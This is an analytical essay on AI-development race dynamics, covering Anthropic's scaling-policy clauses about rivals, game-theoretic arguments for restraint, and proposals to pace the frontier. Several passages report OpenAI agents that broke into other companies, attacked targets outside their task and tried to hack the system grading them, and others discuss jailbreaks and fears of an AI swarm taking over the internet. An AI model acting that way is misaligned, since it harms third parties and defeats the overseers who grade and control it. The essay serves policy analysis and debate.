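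The grey zone is the best part of this defence because it explains why even an honest alarm could fail. But the argument depends on the evidence and politics of early 2026, which can change. Karnofsky accepts this, and thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances. He objects only to promising one in advance. He also predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on the basis of a policy like this one. Five months later OpenAI did pause training, but after its agents had broken into other companies, a far clearer warning than an ambiguous test result.

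### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In an appendix to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, it sets out what it will do in three situations:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
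- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Two of the three situations include a promise to delay, and their conditions are demanding. To count as highly capable, a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must have roughly doubled the overall pace of AI progress. In the second situation, Anthropic is released from the commitment if even one relevant competitor is careless. Karnofsky acknowledges that a company rarely knows what its rivals are training, and regards the appendix more as a signal of intentions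 than as a solution to the coordination problem.

In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause in other circumstances too. The current text says it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but doesn't oblige it to.

Version 3.0 also introduced a procedure for relying on the displacement claim. Suppose Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because other companies' models pose much of that risk anyway. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how this affected the decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must both approve. This seems a real improvement on a company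 making the argument in private, though Anthropic still makes the comparison itself.

Other developers have also made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the release had happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind took a looser approach in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It described some measures as recommendations for the industry, since they would do little good unless everyone adopted them, and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others followed.

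Each of these clauses is reasonable alone, but they could interact badly. Suppose four companies have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and one then releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. The other three could all drop to 4 and still be more protective than the first. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but after a careless release, each company can argue that relaxing its own safeguards adds little to the existing danger.

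OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise follows from the displacement claim, which gives a careful developer no reason to race against another careful one. Its weakness is that OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and a company that wants to keep competing can usually find a reason to object to a rival's values.

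### What a place at the frontier has bought

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards instead of cutting them to save time and money. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and that some companies had added classifiers against biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted such frameworks since Anthropic did.

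The frameworks then influenced legislation. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund describe the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for this regulation. According to Amodei, Anthropic supported the two state laws and helped craft such legislation. This is the best evidence that taking part gives a developer influence, because a law also binds developers who would never have adopted a framework voluntarily.

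Karnofsky's experience suggests that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry, which makes it much easier to require something developers already do. Only a developer can show that a safeguard, even one proposed by a think tank, works in a product with millions of users.

However, the laws mostly require transparency. Karnofsky doesn't think governments have come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or pauses. Anthropic reports that safety has so far had little influence on federal policy, and Amodei complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even chip export controls and modest regulation, which the company had lobbied very hard for. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for rules covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500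 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Williams and Freund think the company should push harder for regulation, because by its own logic only regulation can solve the problem that made it drop its promise to pause.

It is hard to tell how much of this influence required a place at the frontier. Karnofsky developed and pitched the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, before he worked at Anthropic. METR's original proposal included an escape clause for developers whose rivals rushed ahead, if they openly admitted that their own scaling was no longer safe. So outsiders supplied much of the idea, and a frontier company made it respectable by adopting it first. The timing also helped, because prominent scientists had begun to warn publicly of catastrophe a few months earlier, and the prospects for regulation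 were about as good as they have ever been.

Inside the company, the policy's effects are easier to trace. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would be much less resistant to *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, if the policy hadn't made resisting them a goal for many teams. People disagree about how much protection this gives. Amodei calls the classifiers highly robust even against sophisticated attacks, whereas the commenter who complained about the broken promise guesses that about ten hours of effort will defeat the safeguards of basically any model. The commenter admits to having spent only about five hours thinking about the matter.

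If companies copied Anthropic's promise, they may also copy its retreat. Williams and Freund worry that some will weaken their commitments without adding the new risk reports that Anthropic introduced to compensate. The more the race to the top has succeeded, the more careful Anthropic's rivals are, and the less dangerous it is for Anthropic to fall behind them. Anthropic's supporters therefore can't claim full credit for reforming the industry and also call the rest of it reckless.

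### The same argument about countries

Amodei expects authoritarian countries to keep developing AI even if every company in the democratic world agreed to slow down, or governments forced them to. He can't see how anyone would persuade those countries to stop, because AI has enormous economic and military value and he sees no meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

The rival Amodei fears here is China's government, and he worries more about the power AI could give it than about its carelessness. China is second only to the United States in AI, is an autocracy and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. With powerful AI, it might be able to watch everybody, identify dissenters before they organise, and field armies of autonomous drones that never refuse an order. It might then also dominate other countries, since Amodei thinks only a country with comparable AI could defend itself.

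The national version of the argument rests on a different assumption, that developers can control very powerful AI. A dictator can use AI to hold on to power only if it does what the dictator wants. If nobody knows how to control such systems, a Chinese one and an American one might be about equally disastrous, and being first would be worth little. The national version is therefore strongest for people who think control is fairly achievable and misuse is the greater danger. People who mainly fear losing control of AI should give the argument less weight, unless they expect American developers to be much better at controlling their systems. Amodei takes both dangers seriously and admits that building AI carefully is in tension with staying ahead of autocracies.

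He doesn't treat democratic governments as safe owners either, and warns that they could turn the same tools on their own citizens. He also lists AI companies as a risk, which he finds awkward to say as the head of one, but he still ranks China's government first among these risks.

He also argues that democracies could delay autocracies by a few years by denying them chips and the machines for making them. Democracies could then use part of that time to build AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead, with common laws to restrain the race among their own companies. He sees some chance of global restraint on biological weapons too, since even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks. On this view, the risk of being overtaken limits how long a country can hold back, and a larger lead allows a longer delay.

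## The view that restraint matters because the race is made by its participants

Amodei treats the race as a condition that careful developers have to work within. Others think the developers keep it going, partly by believing that they have no choice. If so, restraint can weaken the competition that supposedly makes restraint pointless.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, made the fullest case for this view in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace complained of a double standard among people who feared that AI would kill everyone. They had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet they dismissed slowing AI down because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. Grace favoured slowing down only tentatively, and mainly wanted people to think about it before ruling it out.

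### Technologies that people held back

Grace argues that societies often slow down valuable technologies out of caution or moral concern, although many people regard refusing a technology as extreme and futile. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Geneticists who had learned to splice DNA organised a moratorium, then agreed on guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. Hardly anybody tries to clone humans or edit the genes of babies, and as far as Grace knows, countries never explicitly agreed on this. China imprisoned a scientist who did edit babies' genes.

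Valuable technologies can also stall when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think, and that people make real choices about technology despite them.

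Her list has the same weakness as the determinists' lists of simultaneous inventions. She chose the technologies because people had slowed them, so the list can't show how often this happens. Governments and public distaste did most of the slowing. The moratorium on splicing DNA is the clearest case in which the researchers themselves stopped, and they did so together. Barnett and colleagues would also deny that a country can refuse advanced AI with as little loss as it can refuse human cloning.

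Grace answers that this depends on what the AI would do. If it would probably destroy the people who built it, it is worth nothing to them, and they have no economic incentive to build it. They might still build it by mistake, but better information could prevent that, much as people everywhere avoid eating sand without a treaty.

### Which game the developers are playing

Grace uses some simple games to argue that "arms race" may be the wrong name for the situation. In her arms race, two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In a second game, which she calls the suicide race, anything that either player builds destroys them both, and each loses 10 units as well as any building costs. A third game has a 50% chance of turning out like either of the others. One player's payoffs are as follows:

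| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, building is the better choice in the arms race but not in the suicide race. At a 50% risk, each player does best by copying the other. If the rival builds, a player gets −6 by building and −10 by not building. If the rival doesn't build, a player gets −1 by building and 0 by not building.

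With the same payoffs, the players are in an arms race if the risk of destruction is below 45%. Between 45% and 90% they should copy each other, and above 90% neither should build. These thresholds depend on numbers that Grace made up, which treat extinction as no worse than losing the race. If extinction is ten times as bad as losing, the lower threshold, above which building alone isn't worthwhile, falls to about 8%, while the upper one stays at 90%. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. That range includes the 8% threshold, so the developers could plausibly be in either the arms race or the copying game.

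In the copying game, a player's best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. At a 50% risk, with Grace's original numbers, a player should build if it thinks the rival is more than 20% likely to build. If extinction is ten times as bad as losing, that threshold rises to 92%. Slight suspicion is therefore enough to start a race between players who fear losing about as much as extinction, while players who fear extinction much more can hold back even if they think the rival will probably build.

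A common objection to restraint is that a single defector defeats it. This holds in the copying game, where a player who knows that the rival will build should build too. Grace therefore tried a richer model, in which each developer divides its effort between safety and speed, and some of its safety work also helps its rival. In one example, an unsafe system has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and half the benefit of the first developer's safety work reaches the rival. The first developer still does best by putting everything into safety, even though it is then certain to lose the race. Its safety work makes the winner's system about half as dangerous, whereas racing would only give it an even chance of winning with an unsafe system of its own.

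This result depends heavily on the rival using the safety work. If the rival ignored it, the rival would be just as dangerous as before, and the first developer would have given up its chance of winning for nothing. Grace says the models probably aren't very good, and uses them only to show that it is far from obvious whether to speed up or slow down, even when the other side is racing.

In a shorter article, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) stressed another difference from an ordinary arms race. One side can win an arms race by pulling ahead, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

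### How talk of a race can start one

If developers or countries are in something like the copying game, talk of a race can start one. Suppose American developers speed up because they hear that China is racing. Chinese officials notice and speed up too, which the Americans take as proof that they were right. This can happen even if nobody lies and neither side wanted a race.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the dangers of describing AI development as a race and of an actual race, including a greater risk of conflict and an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance. They acknowledged that the description reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI. They looked for other descriptions that would encourage countries to work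 together.

In the late 1950s, during the Cold War arms race, leading American experts were convinced that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use them for blackmail or a surprise attack. This "missile gap" did not exist. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) cites the episode as a reason to gather good intelligence about rivals and assess it soberly. Such intelligence would also reveal a rival that really was ahead.

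Some of the people who promote the idea of an AI race benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. *Against the new space race* objects that such rhetoric pressures governments to regulate less and makes technology look like a contest only one country can win. A 2026 anthology from the Bennett School at Cambridge warns that the power of the race idea doesn't come mainly from its accuracy.

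Racing can also defeat its own purpose. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that unreliable AI in critical infrastructure could cause deadly mistakes and give adversaries weaknesses to exploit. A country that lowers its standards to stay ahead could therefore end up less secure. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing to build it, then a rival that expects to lose has a strong reason to attack before the race is over.

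None of this shows how much of the present competition comes from talk. Companies would still compete for customers if everybody stopped using the word "race". In November 2026 Altman called the "race dynamic" between AI developers "a bad thing" and said the times called for more caution, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Yet OpenAI and Anthropic still compete fiercely. Grace had guessed, admittedly with little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant AI lab leaders would slow things down a lot. At least two of those leaders now say much of what she hoped they would, so either her guess was too optimistic or leaders also need to trust each other before they slow down.

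### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The history of three leading companies is more concrete evidence that the participants make the race. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander observed that people worried about AI safety had started the best AI companies, and for safety reasons.

DeepMind came first, in 2010. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Another, Demis Hassabis, has said that as superintelligence approached, it might be best to stop improving the systems for a while and analyse them in minute detail. Alexander speculates that DeepMind hoped to gather all the talent in one place under cautious leaders, who could then take their time checking everything instead of racing. Google bought the company in 2014.

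OpenAI followed in 2015, with Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. According to one headline, Musk founded it to make sure AI didn't destroy the world. The founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it incorrectly. Alexander points out that they can't have been trying to avoid a race, because they probably started one by creating a rival to DeepMind. Altman's explanation involved protecting humanity from dangers such as asteroids. Alexander finds this weak, since the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of extinction per century at 0.0001% from asteroids and 10% from AI. He thinks Altman may have preferred OpenAI to DeepMind because it was a nonprofit, which would stop a few rich people from taking all the gains.

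In 2021, seven former OpenAI employees led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said the group left mainly because it felt OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part. According to Alexander, most of an early $580 million investment came from people convinced by the company's safety pitch. Many of them were effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good.

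At least once, and probably twice, people who distrusted an existing developer responded by creating another. The displacement claim treats the set of competitors as fixed and concerns which of them will lead. Here the same reasoning added competitors, and each new company gave the others another rival they could lose to. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned in September 2026, saying the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

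The history also gives reason to doubt that a founder's caution will last. If Anthropic's founders were right about OpenAI, a company created to make AI safe had lost the trust of some of its safety researchers within six years. The same could happen at another careful developer, so anyone who joins or funds one is betting that it will stay careful.

But we can't tell from this sequence how fast AI would have advanced without these companies. DeepMind might have kept a comfortable lead and taken its time, or another group at Google, or Facebook, might have built large language models a year or two later with less interest in safety. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT probably changed the pace more than the founding of any company, but someone else might soon have released a similar product. The evidence about motives is also imperfect, because much of it comes from announcements in which founders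 were trying to attract staff and money.

### When everyone expects somebody else to do it

Suppose five developers can build a dangerous system, and each builds it because they expect the other four to build it anyway. Each is right about the other four, but only because they all reasoned the same way. If each had expected the others to refuse, that expectation could have come true instead.

How much one developer's refusal can prevent depends partly on how many others could build the same system. Suppose each developer independently has a 90% chance of refusing. With five developers, the chance that the other four all refuse is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so the fifth one's choice will probably decide whether anybody builds the system. With 50 developers, the chance that the other 49 all refuse is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6%. Refusal can therefore prevent more at the frontier, where few developers can compete,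 than after the methods and chips have spread.

AI capabilities may spread quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI whom Grace quotes, expected that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. He thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook would destroy the world about a year later.

Grace thinks even a year's delay would be worth having, because safety researchers would have more time and relations between countries might improve. Public opinion can also change very fast, as it did when Covid spread in February 2020, and an alarmed public might allow a longer delay. Her reply is strongest if people use the extra year well, and much weaker if the remaining developer is so careless that nothing learned in that year affects what it builds.

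A small number of researchers who refuse capability work might also discourage others who don't share their fears from doing it. Some norms survive even though few people believe in the reasons for them, because anyone who doesn't support them risks public criticism, and refusal could work the same way. Turning down a well-paid job is also more convincing than signing a petition, since people rarely give up that much money for a belief they don't hold.

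Norms of this kind are limited because shame works best on people who already care. Alexander argued in 2022 that a campaign to shame AI companies would mainly hurt DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and hand the lead to companies such as Facebook and Salesforce. He asked whether safety advocates would rather see OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He made up the dates, and admitted that the answer might change if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060. So even he allows that refusal could delay superintelligence by several years, and the disagreement is about whether that delay is worth having a less careful developer in the lead.

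Grace's examples also involve norms that people have little to gain by breaking, such as the norm against wearing a top hat to work. A company that broke a norm against advanced AI might gain an enormous amount, so that norm would probably need laws to support it.

Alexander also worried that safety researchers who turned against the companies would lose funding for good safety teams and access to the latest models. He thought other AI researchers might come to see safety researchers the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Grace accepts that companies might punish advocates of a slowdown, but she objects to calling such advocacy a betrayal. She thinks most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that none of them has a right to endanger it.

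Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a moral argument that holds even if somebody else is certain to defect. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he is unsure whether it can be right to build something that threatens everyone's life on the grounds that the competition would do it less safely. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". By this standard, a company that says the race has trapped it should be working very hard to end the race, and outsiders can check whether it is.

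### The statement against Anthropic

Soares co-signed a statement that the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The center is a San Francisco nonprofit whose executive director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote the rule about capability externalities.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, "yet races to build it first". Its signers accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater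 good".

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports some more specific charges from the center itself. The center said that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist and Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Leaders of PauseAI signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

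The number and variety of people who agree are striking, but they can't all want the same thing from Anthropic. PauseAI wants it to stop building AI, and Verdon presumably doesn't. The phrase "self-serving regulation" can also appeal both to people who think Anthropic wants too much regulation and to people who think it wants too little.

The statement is mainly an attack on Anthropic's claim to be the careful competitor. Hendrycks described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". If he is right, the displacement argument is especially risky when made by a company that benefits from believing it. But the signers also say that Anthropic's rivals are racing towards the same goal, and they don't explain what would happen if Anthropic alone stopped. They accuse Anthropic more of hypocrisy than of being the most dangerous company. Steven Adler, a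 former OpenAI safety researcher, goes further, telling Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

The statement could still affect the race by changing where safety-minded people are willing to work. It doesn't seem to have deterred investors, who bought a record $81.3 billion of shares in the offering, according to NPR.

Anthropic's public answers have been general. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create a race to the top and remained true to its vision of AI that puts safety and humans at the center. At the stock market opening, Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems, and to take as long as necessary to be confident they are safe and will stay under human control. He was responding to worries about shareholder pressure, and said the company would not bend to business or political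 pressure. That promise goes further than Anthropic's written policy, which rarely obliges the company to pause.

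## The view that developers should slow down only together or within their lead

Some people want AI development to slow down but accept that a careful developer who slows down alone may lose the lead to a careless one. They conclude that a developer should slow down only if its competitors do too, so that nobody gets ahead by refusing, or if it is in the lead and speeds up again before anybody overtakes it.

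Either condition would keep a worse developer from taking the lead, which is the source of harm in the displacement claim. But both are hard to meet. A company that waits for its rivals has to be able to check whether they have slowed down, and a company that is using up its lead has to know how large the lead is.

Amodei is now the best-known supporter of this view. He accepted the displacement claim about countries before he called for a slowdown. In a ChinaTalk interview, he raised a common objection to American AI laws, that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, and called it "absolutely correct".

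### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers warned that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time", they wrote, but every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They added that nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

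They did not yet ask anybody to slow down, and they left open what the tools would be and what should trigger their use. Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. He thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Amodei and four of his co-founders. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 names, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start his own company. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, was notably absent. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes,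 about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, so the statement is better evidence of their views than of the average employee's.

Mowshowitz admires the wording because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is or whether to act now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dislikes it for much the same reason. He suspects that "address emerging risks" makes the public think of models that break into other companies, while many signers are thinking of machines that replace humanity. He also objects to the opening line, which calls a better future possible but "not guaranteed". He argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of collapsing was 2–20% or 90%, the authorities would close it at once.

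The premise that nobody can slow down alone is easy to overstate. The signers wrote only of pressure, and OpenAI had just paused training by itself after its agents broke into other companies. Signing the statement also requires nothing further, so a capability researcher could sign it and continue the same work. One signer at OpenAI, Geoff Penington, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now kind of wished they were harder. A researcher who practised unilateral restraint would presumably stop looking for them.

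### Why slow down now

Amodei went further in September, when he called for companies to slow down in practice. He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one, because nobody could have done much with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that using them to study *alignment* (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do all these things, so researchers can learn a great deal from them about what goes wrong.

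Two developments persuaded Amodei that the extra time was now worth having. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. Second, in the July incident at OpenAI, agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that in 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

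Amodei's argument about 2023 is good for technical research, since a safety researcher probably learns more in a month from a model that can deceive people than from one that can't. It is much weaker for laws and institutions. Governments could have used extra time in 2023 to set up regulators, train inspectors or open talks with China, none of which required a capable model. Amodei counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down now. His argument could also justify putting off a slowdown forever, since next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. He avoids this conclusion only because he thinks the danger is now months away.

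### What a lead can buy

By pacing, Amodei means that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders should confirm it. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.
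2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains Amodei's view that, until the third step succeeds, democracies can slow down only by the lead that American companies have over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei fears Chinese military dominance, and he also expects those projects to take alignment risks that American companies avoid.

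Under this rule, a leader can delay its own progress by the length of its lead. Suppose the follower is *L* months behind and keeps its usual speed, while the leader slows to a fraction *s* of its maximum speed. The follower catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. In that time the leader makes *sL*/(1 − *s*) months of full-speed progress, so it ends up exactly *L* months behind its original schedule, whatever *s* is. With a nine-month lead, it can stop for nine months or run at half speed for eighteen, and either way it reaches the next capability nine months late.

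The American lead looks too short for Amodei's purposes. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he puts the usual gap between American companies at a few months or less, and their usual lead over China at no more than six to twelve months. A company acting alone can therefore delay by a few months at most without losing its lead. If all the American companies slow down together, they can delay for perhaps six to twelve months before China catches up. To get the year or two that Amodei wants, they would probably need either a longer lead or an agreement with China. Besides the chip controls he already favoured, he hopes to protect the lead by blocking China's access to foreign data centres and by stopping Chinese developers from stealing or copying American models.

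Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never defines the lead. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots in its factories, and an American company's advantage in September could disappear in October. If officials don't know whether the lead is four months or twelve, they can't tell how long developers can safely slow down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the length of the lead matters less than America's much larger stock of AI chips.

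The rule also gives every developer a reason to race first, since only a leader has a lead within which to slow down. Amodei partly concedes this in his second essay, published in November. He writes that a company in front has more power to pull the rest of the industry towards better safety practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that a company that is behind also has some of this influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks these admissions undermine the strategy, because a company that can improve its rivals' practices without leading has less excuse for speeding everyone up by taking the lead.

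### Five principles for a law

In the second essay, Amodei outlined a US law for companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

- **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally, and discloses any serious incidents.
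- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test frontier models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government can block a release, and even training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic offered voluntarily becomes compulsory for all frontier companies.
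- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company has to wait before using it to make future models more capable.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The law limits how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the last principle, a company could not train or deploy a model beyond a capability threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. This is close to the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February, except that it would bind every frontier developer at once, so a company that kept it would no longer have to worry about an American rival that hadn't made the same promise.

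Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. As soon as a new model is ready, a company can normally use it to develop the next one. Under this rule, the company's researchers would have to keep using the previous model for another two or three months. They would still make progress in that time, so the rule would delay the next model by less than the waiting period. Anthropic has already adopted a shorter wait as an experiment.

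The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much the waiting period would delay automation. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that if the period began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland calls the assumptions generous. A company might well avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significant". A delay of two to five months would fit inside America's lead, so it would satisfy Amodei's rule about China, but it would fall well short of his year or two.

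Lifland supports the first three principles but doubts that capability thresholds are the right way to slow AI development. He would prefer a cap on the computing power companies devote to AI research. That seems easier to enforce, because an inspector can measure computing power, whereas deciding whether a model's safety has kept up with its abilities takes judgement. Lifland expects bitter arguments about such judgements, because the science of risk assessment is so primitive, but he would still rather have the government make the judgements than the companies.

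Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also says companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the law.

### Whether companies need the government

Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, wants to know why companies that say they want to slow down need the government's permission to do so.

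The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*, gave the fullest account of Sacks's argument, drawn from a Bloomberg interview. Sacks said that making its products safe is one of a company's basic duties, and that companies shouldn't ask for exemptions from antitrust law or liability in return. He felt they were bargaining. He opposes an industry-wide slowdown, and he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic". But he would accept transparency and auditing rules if the auditors were truly independent. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, his main remedy is product liability, without a system of government approval.

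Sacks is right that a company can slow down without anyone's permission. Anthropic did so in November, when it put off training its next model. So a company can slow down somewhat despite competition, and one that says it can do nothing alone is exaggerating.

Amodei argues that even if most companies behave perfectly safely, a single defector is enough to put the public at risk. Anthropic had also argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that it thinks is missing. (Stephen Downes quotes this in a commentary on Amodei's first essay.) A company is still responsible for doing what it can by itself, but these problems explain why voluntary action would stop at a few months.

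Liability is also a weaker incentive than Sacks suggests. Courts award damages after the harm is done, and a company can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster would cost society ten times what the company is worth, the company stands to lose only a tenth of the cost. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone isn't enough.

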